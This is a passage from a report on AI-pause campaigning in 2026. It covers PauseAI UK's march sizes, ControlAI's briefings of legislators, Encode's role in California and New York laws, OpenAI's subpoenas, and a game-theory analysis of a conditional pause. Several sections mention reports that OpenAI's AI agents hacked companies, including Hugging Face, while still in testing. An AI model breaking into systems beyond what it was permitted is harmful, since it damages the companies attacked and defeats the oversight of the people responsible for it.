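Miller has asked people not to take his doubling time of seven months as a precise figure, but the claim is specific enough to test. If *t* is the number of months since 28 February 2026, and 300 people marched that day, then

attendance = 300 × 2^(*t*/7).

By this formula, the crowd reaches a million in December 2032, after about 11.7 doublings. It predicts about 710 people for the march on 21 November 2026, almost nine months after the first. TASS counted 1,000 and the other reports are too vague to rule out 710, so the prediction was reasonably good. If TASS was right, Miller also met his target of at least doubling the February turnout at his next big protest.

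The two counts are rough, so they fit very different rates of growth. The last row below assumes "hundreds" means 400, which is a low reading.

| February count | November count | Doubling time | A million marchers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 months | Early 2031 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 9 months | Early 2034 |
| 300 | 400 | 21 months | 2046 |

The comparison may also overstate or understate PauseAI UK's growth, depending on whose marchers are counted. Half of the February crowd came with Pull the Plug. If only PauseAI's half is counted, the starting figure is about 150 people, and growth has been much faster than Miller claims.

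Attendance at earlier protests doesn't establish how fast the protests are growing. The series begins with two people in 2023, so almost any increase will look steep, since a third person alone raises attendance by half. In February 2026 Miller announced that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but he has acknowledged that the one in February 2025 was smaller. He was busy at the time and put much less work into it, which is a reasonable explanation but means that attendance partly reflects how hard the organisers worked.

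The events of September make steady doubling look even less plausible. Miller told Foot that the group had grown along an exponential curve for three years, and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Reports of AI agents hacking companies and Coxon's warning had brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. This fits Miller's belief that alarming evidence recruits people, but one jump is no reason to assume another every seven months. Few of the new supporters marched in November. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up and every marcher was one of them, about one in twenty came.

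The closest thing to a second series is the four marches that one organiser held in San Francisco. If attendance had doubled every seven months from nearly 200 in March, about 430 people would have marched in November. AFP counted 150, after "dozens" in September. San Franciscans had read the same alarming news as Londoners, and many of them live within walking distance of the companies in it, so AI progress alone is evidently not enough to draw large crowds. However, the decline may be smaller than it looks, because Trazzi, the organiser, counted the first march himself while AFP counted the last, one march was on a weekday, and by November his supporters elsewhere had their own rallies.

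For the same reasons, attendance figures from London and San Francisco should not be plotted as one trend. A chart running from London in February to San Francisco in July and back to London in November would mix different organisers, demands and ways of counting. Adding up the attendances would not give the size of the movement either, because committed activists go to several protests. PauseAI UK could make its claim much easier to check by having someone count every march in the same way, for example from photographs taken at a fixed point on the route, and publishing the result even when turnout fell.

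## ControlAI and the campaign to win over legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, lobbies politicians directly by emailing them to ask for a meeting. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed British parliamentarians, usually one at a time, on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The group started with no contacts in Parliament, and only about three of its 9 to 15 employees worked on this outreach. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 public supporters in the UK's legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is not an independent audit. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote it, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

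### From a cold email to a public signature

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She explains how she did it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

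She first looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others as well. If they didn't reply, she kept writing, because the reason was usually a full inbox. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting.

Two people from ControlAI usually give the briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT occasionally. Their few staff rarely had time to research it, and one told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

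She opens by handing the politician the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. If she began by claiming that AI could kill everyone, she would have to prove it on her own authority. She then explains how engineers train AI systems and why they can't fully predict or control them. When some politicians reply that the executives are hyping their product, she answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. She suggests asking anyone who says this whether boards always prevent harm.

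At the end she asks the politician to sign a statement. Politicians are polite to visitors, so she puts little weight on compliments and treats a signature as the real sign of agreement. ControlAI publishes the signatory's name on its website, where the next politician can see it. She also asks whether a colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she has trouble reaching that person.

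Constituents can use a web tool to write to their representatives, but it has produced few signatures in Britain so far. About a quarter of ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000 people is British, and those subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. According to lgonza, these led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. The emails may also have helped indirectly, for example by making an MP more willing to accept a meeting.

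### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then says that specialised AIs "boost growth, innovation, and public services", whereas "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It concludes that the UK can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

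The list grew quickly at first. ControlAI (2025) announced on 11 November that Lord Goldsmith was the 90th politician to sign, less than a week after announcing the 85th. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* gives a total of more than 110. By May 2026 there were 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 7 per cent of MPs had therefore signed. The published total barely changed after that. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" at the end of July, and Alex Sobel, a signatory, still gave the figure as "over 125" when explaining his bill to ban superintelligence.

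García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she and her colleagues had met by May 2025 signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at about 48.5 per cent of meetings with politicians who were not yet supporters. ControlAI may have become more persuasive or calculated the two rates differently. The later rate also leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. There seem to have been many of them, because 160 meetings at 48.5 per cent would yield about 78 signatures, well short of 125. The rate would not hold for Parliament as a whole, because politicians who give 45 minutes to a group warning about AI are probably more open to its case than those who never reply.

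### Regulation or prohibition

The signatories endorsed binding rules, but ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports the statement alongside Miotti's own view that countries "should prohibit the development of superintelligence". A politician who signed might want only compulsory safety tests. The sentence about national and global security leans towards a ban, but signing it did not mean endorsing one, so the 125 names are evidence of support for regulation only.

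A better count of support for a ban came on 11 September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because the letter came from MPs and peers, it should be compared with the 93 Westminster signatories of ControlAI's earlier list. Stan names five of its signatories, four of whom (John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler) are also on that list. If the rest overlap as much, most of the Westminster politicians who had asked for regulation were willing to ask for a ban too, at least after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

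### What followed in Parliament

ControlAI counts two debates in the House of Lords among its results. Lord Fairfax, a signatory, secured one on 8 January 2026 and said he feared there might be only "say, five years" to protect humanity from superintelligence, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2026). In another debate on 29 January, a peer recalled the Warnock committee, whose 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos set a standard before the science had reached that point. On 3 February Baroness Berger, who is leading the campaign through ControlAI according to Fortune, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament.

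On 18 March Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. It would also require them to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

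Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which he introduced on 8 September, is also ControlAI's work. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. It would ban such systems and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build one.

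Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Commons had scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day.

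In October the government tabled a new clause to the cyber security bill that would allow ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Sobel had proposed adding emergency powers over AI to the same bill seven months earlier, so ControlAI can claim to have shown ministers that the bill was a suitable place for such powers. But OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in the meantime, which gave ministers a separate reason to act.

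The government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. When an MP asked in May where the bill was, the minister talked about progress on the government's plan for AI and growth (Westminster Brief, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far rules should go. By 2 December, it had decided to seek international agreement first and leave dedicated legislation until later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

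Burnham did take up the letter's idea of using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, none of them a prohibition, that he wants other countries to accept. They concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Burnham attributed his alarm to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and ControlAI had at most made him more receptive.

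### How much a signature costs

A sceptic can reply that signing carries almost no political risk for a backbencher. Signatories ask the government to keep its own promise, and they do not commit to voting against their party. The statement is probably also popular, since 87 per cent of respondents in a British poll by YouGov and ControlAI wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. About half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who do not face voters.

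Backbenchers also have much less power than ministers, and ministers hear mostly from the industry. lgonza reviewed official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI did not mainly target ministers, so these figures don't measure its effort.

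ControlAI responds that the wording made signing difficult. García Martínez recalls that people told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign a warning about extinction. In the post, lgonza rates the commitment ControlAI asked for as "high" and compares the group favourably with eight other British campaigns. One of them, Zero Hour, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill.

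Speed of recruitment is a weak measure of influence, though. Signatures that ask little of politicians can matter when those politicians believe that many voters support the campaign. In the same comparison, Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs to sign a climate motion, which asked even less of them than ControlAI's statement does, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. About 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign.

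Some signatories' later actions are better evidence for ControlAI. Fairfax secured a debate, Sobel introduced a bill, and McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne co-sponsored the shutdown amendment. It took a little courage for the Labour politicians who signed the September letter to ask their own prime minister to support a bill that his government had rejected three days earlier. If party managers told them to vote against a ban, their votes would show how much more they were willing to risk.

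### Congress, Canada and Germany

Connor Leahy runs ControlAI's American operation. He became known in 2019 for re-creating GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in his college dormitory. In the nine months or so to May 2026, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees to brief 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Leahy has also testified to Congress. He told Democracy Now! that his testimony was basically the same as what he had just said on the programme, where he argued that developers do not understand the systems they build and that governments should make creating superintelligence as illegal as building a nuclear bomb.

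Leahy considers awareness "the number one bottleneck". He said that most people he talks to in Congress haven't heard about the danger, and that many are concerned once they have. This fits García Martínez's experience, but lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation. ControlAI has briefed the British prime minister's office and given it a full draft bill, and Burnham now speaks openly of a "dangerous tipping point", yet his government still rejects a ban. A politician can understand the argument and disagree with it, or decide that acting alone would be useless.

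In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, reports that the House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches.

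RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the Sanders bill in London. It cites TIME as proof, but TIME reported only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one". The Sanders bill also differs from ControlAI's proposal. The draft that Miotti has shared with congressional offices in both parties would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, whereas the Sanders bill would pause that development too.

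Both versions of the Sanders bill went to committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he intends to revive it in January, when the new Congress meets. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. More briefings might win some of those votes, but many Republicans would have to defy their own president.

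In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings followed. According to Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the witnesses included Miotti, Leahy, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger. In Germany, ControlAI asks politicians to support a prohibition outright, and its German *Campaign Statement* names one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The list may be short because this is a harder request, or because the work is at an early stage.

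### Is it grassroots?

ControlAI is a professional lobby in the sense that paid staff choose its demands, write its bills and hold the meetings that produce most of its signatures. PauseAI UK also lobbies MPs but relies on volunteers.

ControlAI has a public following. It says it has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages asking their representatives to prohibit superintelligence, far more than the number of people anyone has brought to street protests for the cause. Most of the senders have probably only filled in a form. In Britain, at most about one in five subscribers has sent an email.

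Supporters who want to do more can join ControlAI's local Citizens Chapters or train with Torchbearer Community to meet legislators themselves. One volunteer's *Cheat sheet* for meetings with Congress draws on ControlAI's lessons from more than 140 briefings. It recommends testing new arguments on staffers, who are candid about what works, and accepting a coffee if they offer one. If volunteers like these can win signatures about as often as the paid advisers do, ControlAI's method could spread well beyond its own staff. The Effective Altruism Forum post mentions plans to examine how volunteers have fared with it.

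## Organisations led by young people

Encode, an American youth organisation, started in 2020 as a student network called Encode Justice. By 2026 it was a small professional team that had helped shape several state laws. ControlAI developed in the opposite direction, beginning with paid lobbyists and later starting to train volunteers. Encode asks for rules on frontier AI but does not call for a pause.

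### From bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

Sneha Revanur, a high school student from San Jose, California, was 15 when she launched Encode Justice in July 2020. The group says it began as a campaign against a single ballot measure, which would have expanded the use of algorithms in the state's justice system. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reports that the algorithm would have set the terms of bail, and that critics considered it racially biased. The campaign succeeded, and Revanur told the newspaper that she wanted a youth uprising over technology like those over climate and gun control.

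The group later claimed 1,000 young members across every inhabited continent. Its chapters mostly worked on local problems. A member in North Carolina told the digital rights group EFF that her chapter had run a workshop on AI in policing and asked Cary's town council to limit police surveillance. The chapter had also lobbied state legislators about social media addiction and children's data. Other members taught young people in Chicago about AI and testified in favour of restricting facial recognition.

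In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Revanur described how her views had changed. In 2020 she feared that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to systems that weren't good enough to make them. Friends tried and failed to persuade her that much more capable AI was the greater danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using it every day convinced her that she had been wrong to dismiss their argument. She now thinks society is badly underestimating what AI will be able to do.

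Her story fits the PauseAI UK director's belief that people start to worry when AI itself alarms them, whatever campaigners say. It also explains why Encode could take on catastrophic risk without disowning its earlier work, since both concern people giving up control to machines they don't understand well enough. But while a court can stop using a biased algorithm, rules to prevent catastrophe have to apply to the developer, preferably before it releases the system.

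### Why Encode gave up on student volunteers

At its most active, Encode could get many people to phone their member of Congress or turn out in a particular state. Revanur found that exciting, but she says it was hard to get political results from the efforts of unpaid high school and college students, and that what such networks achieved didn't justify the work of building them.

She also doubted that anyone could honestly claim to speak for the public on AI, because people's opinions vary and many are only half formed. Encode now looks for groups that already have a firm view and lets them speak for themselves. These groups include socially conservative organisations, musicians and actors who fear voice cloning, and mothers who blame companion chatbots for their children's deaths.

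This coalition helped to defeat a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode says it built the coalition and still runs it. Revanur concedes that people with different aims can unite against a common enemy more easily than they can agree on a law. Allies also ask for Encode's support in return. When one of them wants it to back a child safety bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks how the bill would affect free speech before the group agrees.

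### What the state laws gained and lost

California lets outside organisations formally co-sponsor a bill, which can let them help negotiate its text. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI, and recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support it. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended that companies disclose more about safety and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025.

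SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, report on safety when they release or substantially change a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes a concern that a company could try to stay just below one of the law's thresholds, which are 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue.

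SB 1047 was stronger than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and it contained restrictions on deployment that SB 53 lacks. SB 53, Wiener's second bill, originally required audits by outside experts, but the sponsors had to drop this under industry pressure. Without audits, the public depends largely on companies' own accounts of whether they are following their plans.

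Encode did keep one provision that companies wanted to remove. The law covers models that a developer uses internally, and it gives employees a secure way to warn the state about them. Revanur says the provision stayed in mainly because of the advocates in the negotiations. There is no independent account of those talks, but the claim is specific. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a law that applied only to public releases might not have covered them.

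It is harder to say whether California would have passed a law without Encode. By 2025 new models that reason through problems had made legislators more anxious, and Newsom's experts had recommended most of what SB 53 contains. Revanur accepts that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". She argues that the failed bill, SB 1047, made it possible by introducing legislators to the subject, building the coalition and prompting Newsom to convene the experts. That is plausible, but it means that everyone who worked on SB 1047, including its author, shares the credit with Encode.

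Encode had a less formal role in New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Encode says it helped pass the act, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had approved a tougher version in June 2025 that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law and remove the ban. California's governor had also accepted disclosure requirements but rejected a power to stop releases.

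A weak law can do harm if other governments copy it and consider the matter settled. Revanur replies that the standard has risen since. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California had dropped. Encode's *Our values and priorities* says the group lobbied to restore them there. Revanur also admits that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so she values the California and New York laws mostly because they give the states staff and experience they could use quickly in a crisis.

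Revanur's method is to take something a few developers already do and make it compulsory for all of them. She thinks SB 1047 may have asked for too much too soon, and that even the word "liability" frightened people. Her method, however, limits Encode to demanding what the most cautious companies already do. No developer has voluntarily stopped training larger models for good, so the method can't produce a pause unless events change what politicians will accept. Revanur thinks a serious cyberattack might do that, though she hopes it won't take one, and says Encode would be ready to support stronger measures.

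### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode itself. On 19 August a man brought similar papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven recipients.

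The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

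Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to make this public, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. In October he accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation. He said Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of its funding raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary had made the same argument and wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in rival companies.

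OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who was paying for Encode's brief, since Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competing AI company. That didn't justify asking for Calvin's messages about a safety bill, which had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. Johnston said that if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered, "man I wish". Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

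Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would hand over no documents. By 10 October OpenAI had not responded, and no court appears to have ordered Encode to comply. A judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit the following May. The subpoenas still harmed the groups that received them. Revanur recalls that, at the most delicate stage of the bill, her colleagues had to worry about their private messages and about leaks of their conversations with legislators. Field reports that the Midas Project could not get insurance.

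Encode also gained from the dispute. Calvin's account of it was viewed about 6 million times, according to Revanur, and introduced the group to many people in AI. Revanur followed it with a mild statement in which she called OpenAI's concern about collusion reasonable and said the company wanted to be a force for good. When her interviewer suggested that she had been frightened into appeasing OpenAI, Revanur answered that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them.

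OpenAI later backed the Illinois bill, including the audits. Revanur attributes this more to pressure from OpenAI's employees, and to executives realising that fighting every rule was making the public angrier, than to her own restraint. Encode needs companies to accept the laws it proposes, or at least to stop fighting them, so restraint is more useful to it than to a group that wants to shut OpenAI down.

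### Companion chatbots and the campus walkout

Other youth campaigns start from harms that young people already encounter. The Young People's Alliance, which began in North Carolina, has made companion chatbots a high priority. In January 2025 it joined Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. The groups accused its maker of deceptive marketing and encouraging emotional dependence. They wanted the commission to enforce consumer law, which would not affect the race to build more capable models.

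Students demanded a much broader freeze in the October 2026 walkout. Organisers in Boston expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and MIT, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). The concerns they listed included jobs and democracy but not extinction. Not everyone who walked out necessarily wanted a freeze. Nian Farrell-Roman, a student at Northeastern, told Boston 25 News that AI "should be more regulated on both sides".

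The walkout depended on students, but its national sponsor, Irreplaceable, is not a youth organisation. Young people who fear extinction have tended to act alone, as the hunger striker Elliot Callender did, or to join groups of all ages such as Stop the AI Race. Encode is unusual among youth organisations in campaigning on loss of human control, which is one of its priorities alongside children's safety and the concentration of power.

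### What youth adds, and how long it lasts

Young campaigners can say that they will live longest with the results of decisions they had no part in, and many are too young to vote. Journalists like to write about them, as the early comparisons with Greta Thunberg show. Their age also makes heavy-handed opponents look worse. In October 2025 Encode had three full-time employees and a founder who was still in college, so a legal demand from OpenAI, a company worth half a trillion dollars, looked like bullying even to people who accepted OpenAI's reasons.

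These advantages fade as members grow up. A student who learns how a state legislature works may leave for college or a job a year later, whereas some industry lobbyists have known the same legislators for 10 or 15 years. Encode dealt with this by hiring people who would stay, and it became more effective in legislatures partly by becoming less of a youth movement. Calvin, who was 29 when he spoke out about the subpoena, had already worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. By mid-2026 Encode listed ten staff and called itself "a small advocacy team".

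Students also lack money for salaries. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, had raised $125 million for the 2026 elections by the time of Revanur's interview. She thinks much of that money will be wasted because the public wants more regulation, but she says industry lobbyists have often beaten Encode even when it prepared as well as it could.

Encode takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at the top AI companies, and relies on individual donors and foundations. Some of its funders, such as the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, specifically support young people. Others, including the Future of Life Institute, focus mainly on catastrophic risks. The institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence, while Encode still campaigns for audits and disclosure, so this funder evidently doesn't dictate Encode's demands. Funders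 can also influence the movement less visibly, by deciding which student groups can afford to hire staff. A chapter that wants to limit police cameras in one town has to find its own donor or depend on new members also volunteering.

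## What the groups demand: moratorium, conditional pause, treaty or ban

Encode wants companies to disclose more and submit to audits while they continue building AI. The groups that march, go on hunger strike and block doors want a halt, but they disagree about what it should cover, how long it should last and who should impose it.

### Six demands

PauseAI (2024) has the most detailed proposal. It called for a pause on training any models that surpass GPT-4 until people know how to make them safe and can "keep them under democratic control". All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, for example a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They could train a general system above a trillion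 parameters or 10²⁵ computing operations only if they could guarantee its safety.

Four months later, PauseAI (2025) called the pause "temporary" and used a score on a standard test instead of the comparison with GPT-4. It now wanted a faster process that involved the United States and China and that no single country could veto, rather than a treaty signed by every UN member. In both versions, PauseAI admits that nobody may ever learn to control such systems, in which case the pause would never end.

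Stop the AI Race wants a conditional pause. The head of each major laboratory would promise to stop developing frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to the group's website, as quoted by Financial Express. Because the condition covers only "major" labs, one tiny company that kept training would not release the others from the promise. Without "credibly", which the group left out of its invitation to the second march, a laboratory might have to stop on a rival's word alone.

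The invitation cites three statements by the companies as a start: Hassabis's hedged yes at Davos, Dario Amodei's remark that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, and a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to AGI. None is the promise the group wants, and Amodei's remark assumes far fewer competitors than there are. In July, the group proposed a temporary international halt during which researchers would, according to Hindustan Times, work on narrower AI and on safety. When the group asked Trump and Xi for a treaty in November, TVN quoted Clémence Peyrot, head of the French PauseAI group, as saying that people cannot trust companies to guarantee their safety and that only an agreement between states can stop the race.

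Irreplaceable's demand for a "freeze" varied from city to city. Protesters in Colorado wanted a freeze until there are rules "that give the public a say", according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. The Denver organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, and Boston 25 News reported a demand for a national freeze.

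ControlAI wants countries to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Its ban would let OpenAI stay in business, but in July 2025 Stop AI wanted the US government to close OpenAI and every other company trying to build AGI, and to outlaw such work permanently. Stop AI's press release uses "AGI" as another name for "smarter-than-human AI" (Stop AI, 2025), so the two groups want to prohibit more similar things than their terms suggest.

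The newest demand is a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which protesters took to Anthropic's offices in November 2026. Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* says that "the next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research." Under the ban, today's models could keep helping engineers, but no stronger model could work on its own successor. Raemon (2026) described the main request in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* as a government ban, a voluntary stop by the labs, or both.

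| Group | Who must act | What stops | What may continue | What ends the halt | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Governments, above all the US and China | Training of powerful general AI | Narrow AI, such as cancer diagnosis from images | Knowing how to build it safely, plus democratic control; possibly never | An international agency |
| Stop the AI Race | Heads of all major laboratories; since November also Trump and Xi | Development of new frontier models | Existing systems, narrow AI, safety research | Not specified | Not specified, but the others' pause must be "credible" |
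| Irreplaceable | Congress and state governments | AI development; in Denver also new data centres | Unclear | Safety rules and public oversight | Unclear |
| ControlAI | Governments worldwide | Superintelligence; its British bill would also let ministers restrict "precursors" | All other AI | No planned end | Governments |
| Stop AI | US government | AGI, and the companies building it | AI short of AGI | Nothing | Not specified |
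| Ban RSI | Anthropic first, then other companies or legislators | Use of models stronger than today's for AI research | AI development at its present pace | Not specified | Not specified |

The groups disagree mainly about how much AI development to stop. ControlAI's proposal would cost the economy least, because companies could keep building better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. Ban RSI objects that "nobody knows where the edge is" and that a pause just short of it would be fragile. The precursors clause in ControlAI's British bill partly addresses this objection, but ministers would have to decide which precursors are dangerous. Ban RSI admits that its own ban would only keep progress from speeding up, so developers could still reach superintelligence at today's pace. It calls the ban a bare minimum and would prefer a full, coordinated pause.

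A group may demand more than it expects to get. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its impact will probably come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible.

### A worked example of the conditional pause

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their employers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit both. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that companies asking for a slowdown "could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

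An example with two laboratories, A and B, shows what a company risks by pausing and how a conditional promise reduces that risk. Each gets 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If A promises to pause but secretly races, it gets 4 points as long as nobody notices. If B finds out, it resumes racing and A gets 1.

The promise is enough to deter open cheating. If A resumes training in public, B resumes too, and A ends up with 1 point instead of 3. For secret cheating, let *p* be the chance of detection. A can then expect

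4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* points.

This exceeds the 3 points from an honest pause only if *p* is below one third. Even an inspection system that catches only half of all cheats would make honesty the better choice.

But the result depends heavily on the prize. If the undetected racer gets *V* points instead of 4, cheating earns more points on average whenever *p* is below (*V* − 3)/(*V* − 1).

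| Prize for undetected cheating | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 21 | 90% |
| 101 | 98% |

Many activists and executives think superintelligence would give its owner enormous power. If they are right, the bottom rows of the table are the relevant ones. A pause that depends on near-certain detection needs much better inspection than companies can arrange by watching each other.

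Penalties make cheating less attractive. With a prize of 11 points and a further loss of 10 for a cheat who is caught, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 40 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without the penalty. A treaty can impose such a penalty more easily than a promise between companies can. Fear of losing control also discourages cheating. Suppose A believes there is a 15 per cent chance that it would lose control of what it built, and that it would then lose 50 points. The prize of 11 is then worth only 0.85 × 11 − 0.15 × 50 = 1.85 points, so A does better to pause even if nobody is watching.

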